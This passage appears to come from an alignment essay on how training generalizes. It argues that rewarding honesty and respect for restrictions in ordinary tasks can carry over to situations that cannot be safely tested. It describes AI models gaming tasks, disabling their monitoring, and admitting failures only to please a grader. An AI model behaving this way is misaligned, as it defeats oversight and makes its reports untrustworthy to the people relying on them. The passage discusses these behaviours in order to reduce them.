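The update formula doesn't depend on whether a behaviour is good, so if rewarding a model for gaming one task can lead it to game others, rewarding it for honest work on one task can lead to honest work on others. Turner writes that the alignment result he is most thankful for is how far fine-tuning models to follow instructions generalizes.

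Developers can use this spread to influence behaviour they cannot safely sample. For example, they can reward a model for reporting mistakes and respecting restrictions in ordinary work, without ever giving it a real chance to disable its monitoring. If the same computations would guide whether it disables its monitoring, this training should make it less likely to do so.

Different computations can produce the same good behaviour. A model may admit a failure because it is disposed to be honest or because it expects the grader to reward the admission. Rewarding the admission could strengthen either, but only the first would reliably make the model honest when it believes nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues' results on the promise to avoid a restricted tool suggest that expectations about the grader already have some influence. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the training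 situations so that honesty and pleasing the grader sometimes require different answers. The reward must then favour the honest answer, so developers need a more reliable check than the grader the model has learned to please.
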